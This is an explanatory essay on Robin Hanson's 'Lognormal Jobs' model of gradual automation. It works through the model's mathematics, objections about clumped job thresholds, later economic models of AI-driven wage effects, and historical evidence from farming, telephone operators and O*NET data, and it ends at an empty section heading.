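# Robin Hanson's "Lognormal Jobs" model of gradual automation

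## What the post claims and how the model works

*Lognormal Jobs*, a short post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes a model of automation in which computing power grows exponentially but computers take over human jobs at a roughly steady pace. The model rests on the assumption that jobs differ enormously in how much computing power a machine needs to do them.

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. According to his university page, he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and has worked since 1988 on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. The post probably dates from around 2015, since a reader's comment on it cites *Learning by Doing*, a book the economist James Bessen published that year.

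Hanson wrote the post to argue against a belief he says he often encounters, that because computer technology improves exponentially, its effect on society must grow exponentially too. For example, if computers had taken 1% of jobs and that share doubled every two years along with computing power, it would reach 64% in twelve years. On this view, the first substantial effects of automation are a warning that a "tsunami" is close behind.

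Hanson replies that jobs lost need not rise in proportion to computing power. Each kind of job has a power threshold, the level of computing power at which a computer can replace the humans who do it. If the thresholds are far enough apart, computing power can grow a thousandfold and still cross only a modest number of them. Hanson supposes that the thresholds follow a lognormal distribution, and concludes that exponential growth in computing power then displaces jobs at a linear rate. He allows that jobs may clump at certain levels, which would produce bursts and lulls, so he claims a steady rate only over the long run. He ends by saying that a fairly steady rate is "roughly what we do see", but the post gives no figures to support this.

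"Linear social impact" is a loose phrase for this result. A commenter pointed out that a steady loss of jobs could still have abrupt consequences, for instance if politics changed quickly once displaced workers reached some share of the population. The model gives only a number of jobs and leaves out politics, so it cannot settle whether this would happen. In a 2011 comment on the economics site Econlib, Hanson himself wrote that he expected the pace to speed up and have a large, sudden effect within a century, though not soon.

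### The lognormal distribution

The normal distribution, or bell curve, tends to arise when many small independent influences add up. Values cluster symmetrically around the average, and very few lie far from it. Human height roughly follows this pattern. Allen Downey's chapter *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs* gives the average height in the United States as about 170 cm and the height of the tallest person ever as 272 cm, only 60% more.

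When the influences multiply instead, the result is lopsided, with a long tail of very large values. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the logarithms of such a quantity follow a bell curve, and the quantity is said to have a lognormal distribution. Downey's example is adult weight, which fits a bell curve only after taking logarithms. The heaviest people are much heavier than a bell curve of the weights themselves would predict.

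Base-2 logarithms are convenient for computing power because each unit is a doubling. The spread of the power thresholds is the standard deviation of their logarithms, counted in doublings. With a spread of 10, a job one standard deviation above the median needs 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the computing power of the median job, and a job one standard deviation below needs about a thousandth of it. Roughly two thirds of all jobs lie between those points, a range of about a million to one. With a spread of one doubling, the same two thirds lie within a factor of four.

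One could argue that power thresholds are lognormal because a job's computing needs are a product of many separate factors, such as how much a worker must perceive, how fast, and how many responses there are to choose from. Hanson does not discuss this. He added a line to the post saying that many things are distributed lognormally, with a link to an article on the subject. A commenter who read the article reported that it describes a search for original measurements that fit the normal curve but not the lognormal, and that the search found none. That makes the lognormal a reasonable default, but it is not evidence about jobs in particular. It also does not show how wide the spread is, which matters more than the shape.

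### From thresholds to a rate of displacement

Let the base-2 logarithm of the power threshold follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. If computing power starts at *C*₀ and doubles *g* times a year, its base-2 logarithm after *t* years is log₂ *C*₀ + *gt*. Exponential growth in computing power is therefore linear on the logarithmic scale.

Computers can do a job once computing power reaches the job's threshold. The share of jobs automated by time *t* is therefore the share of thresholds lying below log *C*₀ + *gt*:

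*A*(*t*) = Φ(*z*), where *z* = (log *C*₀ + *gt* − *m*) / *s*

Here *z* is the distance between current computing power and the median job, in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *z*. Differentiating with respect to time gives the displacement rate, the share of all original jobs that computers take over in a year:

d*A*/d*t* = (*g*/*s*) φ(*z*)

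where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. It peaks at about 0.40, when *z* is zero and half the jobs are gone.

The displacement rate is proportional to *g*/*s*, where *g* is the growth rate of computing power and *s* is the spread of thresholds. The factor φ(*z*) determines how the rate changes as automation proceeds.

If computing power doubles every two years (*g* = 0.5) and the spread is 10 doublings, the displacement rate peaks at 0.05 × 0.40, or about 2% of the original jobs a year. Going from a quarter of jobs automated to three quarters means crossing the middle 1.35 standard deviations of the curve, which is 13.5 doublings and takes about 27 years. If the spread is instead one doubling, the rate peaks at about 20% of the original jobs a year, and going from a quarter to three quarters takes 2.7 years.

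Both cases have lognormal thresholds and the same exponential growth in computing power. Their curves have exactly the same shape, but one runs ten times as fast. Hanson's remark that "all we need is a lognormal distribution" is therefore too strong. His conclusion needs a wide spread, because a lognormal with a small spread produces the tsunami, in a nearly straight line. A commenter made much the same point under the post, noting that when the variability is small, as it is for women's heights, a lognormal is almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution and the argument fails.

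### How straight the line is

The automated share follows an S-shaped curve that is only approximately "linear" in the middle. The approximation is decent while the share is between one quarter and three quarters, where the displacement rate stays within about a fifth of its peak, and poor outside that range. The table shows the case with a spread of 10 doublings, in which one standard deviation takes 20 years to cross.

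| Years from the halfway point | Share of original jobs automated | Displacement rate, per year | Rate among remaining jobs, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 2.3% | 0.27% | 0.28% |
| −20 | 16% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| +20 | 84% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| +40 | 98% | 0.27% | 11.9% |

The people Hanson is arguing against are partly right about the early tail of the curve. Forty years before the halfway point, the automated share is small but doubling about every six years, and the displacement rate rises more than fourfold over the next two decades. Someone living through that period would see automation accelerate and have trouble telling the curve from an exponential one. The acceleration fades well before all the jobs are gone. But the model implies a steady rate today only if the economy has already left the early tail, and Hanson does not say in the post where on the curve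 he thinks we are.

An exactly constant rate of automation requires a different distribution, with thresholds spread evenly on the logarithmic scale so that each doubling of computing power automates the same number of jobs. If the lowest and highest thresholds are 40 doublings apart and computing power doubles every two years, computers take over 1.25% of the original jobs each year for 80 years.

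Hanson made the same argument in *This Time Isn't Different*, another Overcoming Bias post, which the blog Afflictor excerpted. He argues that if the machine ability needed to displace humans from each job is spread "somewhat evenly over many orders of magnitude", steady exponential progress in machines will displace workers only slowly. He was responding to the claim that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data had made the latest automation boom different, and he replied that most earlier booms had all three as well.

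This version also has the advantage of being broader, because "how good machines need to be" covers software as well as hardware. A commenter on *Lognormal Jobs* objected that our limited understanding of the problem, rather than computing power, may be holding back self-driving vehicles, and recalled that better algorithms for simulating fluids had reduced the computing needed even faster than hardware had advanced. If better algorithms halve the computing power that every job requires at a steady pace, they amount to a larger *g* in the model. If software gains matched hardware gains, each worth one doubling every two years, the 27 years of the first case would shrink to about 13. The rate would double but stay as steady as before. Algorithms that help with only some jobs are harder to fit into the model, since they change the thresholds relative to one another.

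Hanson (2015) also describes evenly spread thresholds in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, his review of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* for the magazine Reason. Ford had warned that if many jobs needed about the same computing power, falling hardware prices could let computers displace them quickly. Hanson replied that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had "held pretty steady". He took this to suggest that jobs vary greatly in the computing power they require and are spread "rather evenly" along that scale.

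In *Lognormal Jobs*, Hanson derives a steady rate of automation from an assumed spread of thresholds, whereas in the review he infers the spread from the steady rate. This inference is legitimate if one knows how fast computing power grew, because the jobs lost during each doubling then show how many thresholds lay within it. But the steady past rate can't also count as a test the model has passed, because Hanson used it to infer the even spread. The method also measures only thresholds that computers have already crossed. Hanson says we have no particular reason to expect a big clump of thresholds just ahead, but his critics dispute this.

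A bell curve also stays nearly flat for seventy years only if it is very wide. If computing power doubles every two years, keeping the displacement rate within 20% of its peak for that long would require a standard deviation of about 26 doublings. A job one standard deviation above the median would then need some 60 million times the median job's computing power, and computers would have taken half of all the original jobs during those seventy years. With a standard deviation of 10 doublings, the rate would vary more than fourfold over any seventy-year stretch. Evenly spread thresholds allow a rate that is both low and constant for as long as the range lasts. If displacement has been steady for seventy years, the even spread in the Reason review fits it better than the lognormal in the post's title.

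### The rate among the jobs that remain

All of these rates are shares of the original jobs. A worker in the middle of the process would instead care about the chance that a computer takes over the job they hold now.

One commenter on the post objected that the displacement rate grows roughly linearly with time, so the number of displaced jobs grows quadratically. This is a reasonable approximation for the rising side of the bell curve. Someone replied that this was true of the original jobs, but that the percentage of workers displaced each year should stay "pretty constant in the middle of the distribution" because displaced workers move into the remaining jobs.

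It does not. Suppose that total employment holds up, and that displaced workers spread themselves over the remaining kinds of jobs in proportion to the number of people already doing them. The share of current workers displaced in a year is then the displacement rate divided by the share of jobs still left to humans:

*h*(*t*) = (*g*/*s*) φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*))

Moving workers into the remaining jobs makes their risk climb faster, because the number of remaining jobs shrinks as automation proceeds. The bell curve is equally high one standard deviation below and above its mean, but 84% of jobs remain at the first point and only 16% at the second. The rate among remaining jobs therefore rises by a factor of 84/16, or a little over five. In the last column of the table, it rises from 1.4% to 7.6% a year over forty years, which means the share of workers who lose a job to a computer each year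 goes from about one in 70 to about one in 13. Even if "the middle" means only the stretch from a quarter automated to three quarters, the rate triples.

Evenly spread thresholds would not keep the risk to current workers constant, because losing the same number of jobs each year means losing a growing share of those that remain. To keep that risk constant, each doubling of computing power would have to automate the same fraction of the remaining jobs. That requires thresholds that follow a power law, a distribution that thins out steadily toward the demanding end. The displacement rate measured against the original jobs would then fall every year, so no distribution of thresholds keeps both rates constant.

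The result depends on where displaced workers go. If they mostly move into work that computers are far from being able to do, or if the economy keeps creating such jobs, the risk rises more slowly than the table shows. If they take the jobs most like the ones they lost, the risk rises faster. The thresholds for those jobs may be only a doubling or two higher, so some workers will have to move again within a few years.

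## When the same model predicts a sudden jump

*Lognormal Jobs* predicts gradual automation because it assumes that jobs vary widely in the computing power needed to automate them. If a large share of jobs needs about the same computing power, computers will take over those jobs at about the same time, however slow automation has been until then. A commenter on the post argued that this could well happen, and Hanson's earlier work describes how it might.

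### The clumping objection

The commenter thought Hanson was answering a weak version of the case for sudden change. People who expect a discontinuity, the commenter wrote, usually do so because they think human jobs all require broadly similar hardware, not mainly because computing grows exponentially.

The commenter estimated that perception and motor control occupy more than 5% of the brain. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would presumably have shrunk them if much smaller ones could do the same work. A job that draws fully on sight and skilled movement would then need at least a twentieth of a whole brain's computing power. Going from a twentieth to a whole brain takes 4.3 doublings, or under nine years if computing power doubles every two years. The commenter gave at least a 20% chance that many jobs are like this, and expected a flurry of automation lasting about a decade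 if they are.

Hanson replied that jobs could be a mix of two groups, a wide one whose jobs use little of a brain and a narrow one whose jobs use most of it. He conceded that the displacement rate might then grow suddenly as computing power neared the level the narrow group needs. But he guessed that most jobs are in the wide group.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of jobs have a spread of 10 doublings and the other 30% form a clump with a spread of one doubling, centred 10 doublings above the first group's median. Suppose also that computing power doubles every two years and that displaced workers move evenly into the remaining jobs.

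| Years from the clump's midpoint | Displacement rate, per year | Clump's share of remaining jobs | Rate among remaining jobs, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.8% | 34% | 1.0% |
| −20 | 1.4% | 46% | 2.1% |
| −5 | 1.3% | 65% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 6.8% | 57% | 26% |
| +5 | 0.9% | 2% | 12% |

The displacement rate stays between 0.8% and 1.4% for 35 years, then rises fivefold in five years. A long steady record is therefore weak evidence that no clump lies ahead. The table also supports another of the commenter's points, that employed humans would end up concentrated in the clump. The clump starts with 30% of the jobs and holds about two thirds of those remaining just before computers reach it.

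Hanson also saw no reason for many jobs to clump right at the limit of human ability. He wrote that job requirements vary widely, that jobs demanding more than humans can do don't get done, and that jobs demanding much less lie far from the limit. The commenter answered that harder jobs may also be more valuable. If there are many ways to make a job both harder and more useful, employers have a reason to push jobs toward that limit, and jobs would pile up there.

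Neither of them offered data. To support the objection, the commenter would have to show that the share of a brain a job uses is a fair guide to the computing power a machine needs for it. For some tasks it is a very poor guide. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a computer does a sum in a single operation, while a brain probably needs the equivalent of billions. It has been a better guide for vision. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, recount that in 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain's visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the machine vision systems of the day. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, implied that machines would close the gap around 2016, a prediction the *GATE* paper calls remarkably accurate.

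The commenter would also have to show that hardware is the bottleneck, but admitted that software might be, with some jobs needing much harder software than others. Hanson's side would have to show that the jobs people still hold, weighted by number of workers, stay spread over many doublings all the way up to the most demanding work. Showing a wide spread among jobs already automated would not be enough.

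### Hanson's four-year transition

Hanson had worked out a fast case himself around 1998, many years before the post. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers gradually take over a continuum of jobs, ordered by how much more productive a human is than a computer at each. Computers do the jobs where this human advantage is smallest, and humans do the rest. At the border between them, a human and a computer cost the same for the same work. As computers get cheaper, the border moves toward jobs where the human advantage is larger.

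Let *b* be the share of jobs that computers do and *a*(*b*) the human advantage in the border job. Two facts about the wage determine how fast *b* moves. Since humans and computers cost the same at the border, the wage must equal *a*(*b*) times the cost of computer labour. The wage is also proportional to output per person times the share of jobs left to humans, 1 − *b*, because workers crowd into fewer jobs as that share shrinks. Putting the two together gives

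*a*(*b*) / (1 − *b*) = constant × (output per person) / (cost of computer labour)

Hanson then supposed that the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. For computers to go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters, *a* must triple. The human share must also fall from 75% to 25%, which triples the left-hand side again, for a ninefold increase in total.

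The right-hand side rises when computers get cheaper and when people get richer. A price that halves every two years contributes about 35% a year with continuous compounding, and Hanson assumed that output per person grows by 22% a year. Together these make 57% a year. At that rate, the right-hand side grows ninefold in a little under four years, since the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2 and 2.2 divided by 0.57 is about 3.9.

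Growth of 22% a year is extraordinary, but the result barely depends on it. At an ordinary 2% a year, the same transition takes about six years. The difference in human advantage matters far more. If that difference is a millionfold instead of threefold, the left-hand side must rise by a factor of three million, which takes about 41 years at 2% growth.

If the human advantage follows a lognormal distribution, a threefold difference between those two jobs corresponds to a spread of about 1.2 doublings, and a millionfold difference to about 15. So the 1998 example is the narrow-spread case of *Lognormal Jobs*, with wages added. Hanson introduced the factor of three with the words "for example, assume" and gave no evidence for it. He also gave no evidence for a wide spread in the later post.

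Adding wages limits how sudden the change can be. Even if humans had almost the same advantage in every job, the left-hand side would have to triple, which takes three years at 2% growth. Displaced workers move into the remaining jobs and hold wages down relative to output, which makes people cheaper to employ. *Lognormal Jobs* has no wages, so jobs in which humans had exactly the same advantage would all be automated at once.

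### The rising ocean and the plateau

Hanson described the same idea as a landscape of tasks in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*. The tasks that most favour humans, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing, are on the high ground. Machines do all the tasks under the ocean, and humans and machines are equally good at those along the shore. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises and the shore moves inland. The shore moves steadily on an even slope, but if the water reaches a wide plateau, where many tasks have similar power thresholds, a small further rise floods a huge number of them.

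Hanson expected whole brain emulation to cause a sudden jump. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, model how each part turns input signals into output signals, and run the result on a computer. If the scan and models were accurate enough, the program would behave as that person's brain would. He thought copying the brain without understanding it offered the best chance of reaching human-level machine intelligence within a century.

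An emulation's relative abilities on most tasks would be close to a human's, so one worth using in a few jobs would be worth using in nearly all of them. As Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, once emulations are cheap enough to replace people, "they're cheap enough to do everything".

This helps reconcile the plateau with *Lognormal Jobs*. Ordinary software automates each job at that job's own threshold. Once emulation works, no job a human mind can do needs more computing power than running one brain, so every higher threshold drops to that level. Suppose the spread is 10 doublings and running a brain takes one standard deviation more computing power than the median job. Ordinary software would automate 84% of jobs over many decades, and emulations would then become able to do the other 16% all at once. A wide spread doesn't prevent this jump. Hanson's essay also allows for a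 plateau without emulation, if other machines came very close to human-level thinking.

Hanson believed that flooding the plateau would start a new era of economic growth. Employers could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of those workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and heavier use of computers would make them improve faster. With conservative assumptions, his 1998 model had world output growing 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and 45% a year after it, doubling every 18 months.

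The 2008 forecast was much bolder and extrapolated from past growth. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The transition to farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and the transition to industry about 60-fold. He wrote that if the next transition did the same, the world economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by his own factors gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months.

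Two or three past transitions are also very little to extrapolate from, and the predicted dates are even less certain. Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far under industry, which would make the next transition overdue. Using the 16 doublings he attributed to the growth of animal brains, he got a date of around 2075. The 1998 paper cited his earlier projection, which gave a median date of about 2025 for when the economy would begin doubling every year or two. World output is still growing far more slowly than that.

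Hanson opens the published essay by saying he expects a discontinuity "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that in his last draft he had said only that the economy "may follow" a discontinuity "just as dramatic".

Hanson held the gradual and sudden views at the same time. In 2011 a post on Econlib quoted him as saying that machines were "slowly chipping away" at human jobs and that no flood was imminent. The post's author objected that the early part of a long S-curve can look like a straight line. Hanson left his comment about a "big sudden effect" within a century under this post. His disagreement with people who fear a sudden surge in automation is therefore largely about when it will come and whether today's automation is the start of it.

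### What later models assume about the distribution

Economists have since built more detailed models in which growing computing power automates more and more of a fixed distribution of tasks. Korinek and Suh rank small units of work by the computation a machine needs to do them, and ask what happens to wages if the automation frontier advances exponentially.

In their model the tasks complement one another, so the ones that machines can't do limit total output, and the people who do them earn more than machines. Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful capital can be used for more tasks. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, until an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine and wages fall to what a unit of capital earns. In one illustration, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall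 by about 85% before the share reaches 91%.

Investment can postpone this by making labour scarce again, so the outcome depends on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh work this out for a Pareto distribution, a power law under which the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Wages collapse if that percentage exceeds (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*)/*η*, where *A* is productivity, *ρ* the rate at which people discount the future, *δ* the depreciation rate of capital and *η* people's aversion to risk. With the paper's values, the threshold is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year. In the "business as usual" scenario, the share shrinks by 1% a year and wages keep rising.

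Their condition can be applied to a lognormal distribution, though they do not analyse one. Human tasks shrink each year by the percentage *h*(*t*), the rate among remaining jobs. Under a lognormal, this rate never stops rising, so it eventually passes 18%, or any other fixed limit, and capital accumulation then falls behind permanently. Some tasks always remain for humans because a lognormal has no upper bound, but its tail is too thin to sustain wages.

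The spread determines when this happens. With a spread of 10 doublings and computing power doubling every two years, *h*(*t*) passes 18% about 67 years after the halfway point, when only 0.04% of tasks remain unautomated. With a spread of one doubling, it passes 18% before the halfway point, when about a fifth of tasks are automated. The collapse comes somewhat later in both cases, because automation must first overtake the capital already in place.

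Hanson's 1998 paper has a similar condition. If the human advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. Wages can keep rising if the advantage grows without limit, and fast enough, from easier to harder jobs.

Wages can also collapse when thresholds are evenly spread, which is Hanson's other route to a steady rate of automation. Korinek and Suh assume this spread in their baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task humans can. In that scenario, machines go from doing 61% of tasks to all of them in 20 years, or about 2% of tasks a year. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

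Another scenario resembles Hanson's mixture of a narrow and a wide group. A burst of automation takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse early, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

*GATE*, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, is even closer to Hanson's assumption. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. AI can do a fixed share of tasks at the start, 10% by default. Once effective compute passes a threshold, that share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each doubling automates the same number of tasks until AI can do all of them.

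Erdil and colleagues say they chose this form because it is simple to work with, and that the model would work with any other. They defend the use of compute at greater length, citing scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of its training data, and the long record of general methods with more computation outperforming systems built on human expertise. These arguments support putting compute on the horizontal axis but are not evidence that tasks are spread evenly along it.

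The width of the sloping part is also close to a guess. The paper calls it the "FLOP gap", after floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A small gap makes automation abrupt once it begins. By default the gap covers 55% of the distance, measured in factors of ten, between the largest training run at the start of the simulation and the one needed to automate everything, which is about six factors of ten, or 20 doublings. Erdil and colleagues say they have "only weak evidence" for this setting, and they let users vary it from 40% to 80%.

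Twenty doublings take 40 years if computing power doubles every two years, but AI developers have been scaling up much faster. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimated that effective compute for training frontier systems was growing about tenfold a year, which would cross the gap in six years. Much of that growth came from spending that nearly tripled each year, which cannot continue indefinitely. If spending stayed constant, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year and cross the gap in 11 years. A spread wide enough to make automation gradual under Moore's law may therefore be too narrow at the recent pace of AI development.

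## Has automation been steady in the past?

Hanson infers widely spread thresholds from a displacement rate that he says has barely changed in 70 years, so his argument depends on whether the rate was steady. In the Reason review, he wished for a time series of how fast automation had displaced jobs, and wrote that a high and rising rate "would be an omen worth noticing". The closest substitute is the census, which records people's occupations but not whether they lost their last job to automation.

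### Farms, factories and offices

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, used census and survey data to track the share of US workers in each kind of occupation since 1880. Farming's share declined for the longest time. The 1900 and 1940 shares in the table are calculated from the declines they report, which were nearly 8 percentage points between 1880 and 1900 and more than 13 between 1940 and 1970.

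| Period | Farm share of employment | Points lost per decade | Yearly shrinkage of the farm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1900 | 41% to 33% | 4.0 | about 1% |
| 1900–1940 | 33% to 16% | 4.3 | about 2% |
| 1940–1970 | 16% to 3% | 4.3 | about 5% |

Farming's share fell by a nearly constant number of percentage points a year for ninety years. The yearly percentage decline grew because the same loss came out of an ever smaller group, as in the model when thresholds are evenly spread. Deming and colleagues also describe the decline as a steady 20% per decade, but a constant percentage would have meant losing fewer points each decade, and their figures don't show that slowing. In one place they date the 40% share to the start of the twentieth century, which doesn't fit the fall they report before 1900. Farming's share today is under 2%.

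Blue-collar work, such as manufacturing, construction and transport, held at about 40% of employment until 1960. It then also fell by about four percentage points a decade, reaching 20% by 2010.

Office and administrative support, by contrast, grew from under 12% of US employment in 1950 to over 16% in 1980, then fell to below 13% by the mid-2010s, according to Dillender and Forsythe's *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (2022). That is a loss of about one percentage point a decade, even though the share of secretaries using a computer at work rose from 46% in 1984 to 77% in 1989. The decline has since sped up. Deming and colleagues find that the office share shrank by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the decade after.

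The combined share of jobs in blue-collar and office work fell by roughly five percentage points a decade in the late twentieth century, or 0.5 points a year. If computers caused the whole decline, and computing power doubled every two years, each doubling automated about 1% of all jobs. If every later doubling automated the same share, automating the whole economy would take two centuries. This estimate is rough because trade and changing tastes also shrink occupations, and growing demand can mask job losses from automation.

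These declines support Hanson, but the overall pace of occupational change has varied a good deal. Deming and colleagues measure it with an index they call churn. They sort jobs into about 20 groups and add up the size of each group's change in employment share over a decade, whether a gain or a loss. Sales, for example, fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to the index.

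Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farm work was still disappearing, cars were replacing railroads and clerical work was growing. It was lowest between 1990 and 2017. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), a report from a think tank that favours faster automation, also found occupational churn at a historic low, in data from 1850 to 2015. Churn has risen since the pandemic, and Deming and colleagues leave open whether that will last.

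This record is hard to reconcile with the view Hanson was arguing against. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew more than ten-thousandfold between 1990 and 2017, the period with the least churn in the series. But the rate of change was not quite as steady as Hanson described, because it slowed in the decades when computers spread. Churn also includes growth in occupations, not just decline, and misses any displacement within a group.

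### Bank tellers

Hanson seems to have originally illustrated *Lognormal Jobs* with a chart of bank teller numbers. A commenter objected that, according to Bessen's *Learning by Doing*, teller jobs did not fall as banks rolled out cash machines. Hanson agreed that he should use a different example, and the post now has none.

Another commenter suggested dividing the number of tellers by a measure of the size of banking, such as revenues or assets, which had grown very steeply since the mid-1980s. This ratio would be closer to what the model describes. If machines halve the tellers needed for a given amount of banking while the amount of banking doubles, the number of tellers stays the same even though machines have displaced half the labour. The correction is imperfect, though, because banking may have grown partly because service became cheaper.

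The model also assumes that a computer either can or can't do each kind of job, and that the jobs themselves don't change. Dillender and Forsythe studied more than eight million job advertisements from 2007 and 2010–2016 and found that when firms adopted new office software, they changed office jobs, asking for more skills and adding tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. In local labour markets, a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of office technology cut office employment by about one percentage point, while the share of the population in work rose by about as much. Someone counting jobs would see modest displacement in offices and none overall, though software had taken over many of the old tasks.

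### Telephone operators

Machines took over one common job abruptly. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines how AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, replaced its operators with mechanical switches. Operators had connected calls by plugging wires into a board, but the switches let callers dial for themselves.

In cities of up to 100,000 people, the telephone company typically switched all its subscribers to dial service at once. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 such cities that had switched by 1940 with similar ones that had not. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of employment for that group, but turnover was high, so perhaps 10% to 15% of young women had once been able to get one.

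The women who already had the jobs suffered most. Ten years later they were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Younger women entering the labour market were just as likely to find work as before, often as typists, secretaries or food service workers.

The national transition was slow. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Operators were involved in nearly every other part of the business, so the company first had to adapt its organisation and the technology to each other. Even then, the switches paid for themselves only in larger markets until the technology improved or smaller markets grew. By 1940, 332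 of the nearly 3,000 cities in the data had begun using mechanical switching, an average of about 15 a year.

Local bursts averaged out nationally in this case because cities switched at different times and operators were a small part of total employment. A reader of Hanson's blog described a similar pattern in warehouses. Pickers spend about 80% of their time walking, so a warehouse that buys robots to bring the shelves to them can cut most of its pickers at once. The national number of pickers still falls smoothly because warehouses convert one by one. The decline would be less smooth for a technology that employers everywhere could adopt at the same time.

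The example also shows that a shared threshold need not produce a sudden national jump in automation. Telephone operators everywhere did nearly the same work, so in the model their jobs would have nearly the same threshold, and machines would replace them all almost as soon as the machines could do the work.

### Scholl and Hanson's test

Scholl and Hanson later used data on jobs to test for an automation revolution (*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, 2019). With O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks and features, they analysed 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 US job types were between 1999 and 2019. They reasoned that a revolution driven by a new kind of technology should change how much automation there is, which jobs it affects, and what happens to pay and employment in those jobs.

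Scholl and Hanson first tried to predict how automated each job was. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to future automation explained about 15% of the variation between jobs. The 25 most useful O*NET features explained about 55%, and the other measures added little to them. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Another predictor was the importance of repeating the same tasks. They point out that these features suit traditional, mechanical kinds of automation.

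Neither the best predictors of automation nor its average reported level changed over the twenty years. Jobs that became more automated did not on average gain or lose pay or employment. Hanson reports in his post *Automation* (2019) that only one of six terms testing for such effects was statistically significant, and it linked more automation to more employment.

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* warns that experts' standards may have drifted. An expert in 2019 might call a job "moderately automated" that an expert in 1999 would have called highly automated, so automation could have increased greatly without the ratings showing it. This drift would matter most for the finding about the average level of automation, the one closest to the displacement rate in *Lognormal Jobs*. The finding about predictors is less affected, because if experts became stricter about all jobs equally,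 the differences between jobs would stay the same.

Taken at face value, the flat average is also a problem for Hanson's own model. At the usual pace, computing power doubles ten times in twenty years, and in the model each doubling should have automated more jobs. Scholl and Hanson did find that the features of jobs shifted to make them more suitable for automation, enough to raise the predicted level of automation by about a third of a standard deviation. Drifting standards could explain why the ratings did not rise as well.

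The result on employment also doesn't fit easily with the word "displacement". The ratings measure how automated a job is while people still do it, so the study leaves out jobs that machines have taken over completely. It is therefore good evidence that partial automation has not generally destroyed jobs, but weaker evidence about how often machines replace a job outright.

The journal Economics Letters published a shorter version in 2020. In a May 2025 note added to his 2020 post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson reported Scholl as saying that five more years of data "doesn't change the results much", but gave no figures. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reached a similar conclusion with different data. It examined occupations that writers on automation often cite as at risk and found little sign that job losses in them had generally accelerated or broken with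 trends since 1999.

### Automation as a colonization wave

Scholl and Hanson found that jobs had become more suitable for automation while the features that predict automation stayed the same. In *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Hanson (2019) explained this by comparing automation to the settlement of the United States. Settlers cleared land mostly near existing settlements, because farmers needed neighbours to buy their crops and sell them supplies. The frontier could therefore keep moving west for a long time without much change in farming technology.

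Hanson treats tasks as neighbours if the same person tends to do both, if information or objects pass between them, if they happen close together in place or time, or if people gain from coordinating their details. When a firm automates a task, it usually makes the surroundings more controlled, the inputs more standard and the information more formal, which makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate too. This fits the study's strongest predictor, whether a job's pace depends on a machine, because such a job is already next to an automated task.

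In the terms of *Lognormal Jobs*, each task that a firm automates lowers the threshold for automating neighbouring tasks. Automation would then continue for some time even if computing power stopped growing, at a rate that depends on how fast firms reorganise work at the boundary between automated and unautomated tasks.

A wave of this kind is steady if its frontier stays the same length and advances at a fixed speed, because it then covers the same area every year. If the wave instead spreads outward at that speed from a single point on a plane, its edge lengthens, and the area it covers each year grows in proportion to the time since it started. Hanson did not say which shape the space of tasks resembles. Replying to a reader, he accepted that an uneven landscape would make the process lumpier, as when settlers cross a mountain and reach a good valley on the other side.

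### Slow adoption or widely spread thresholds

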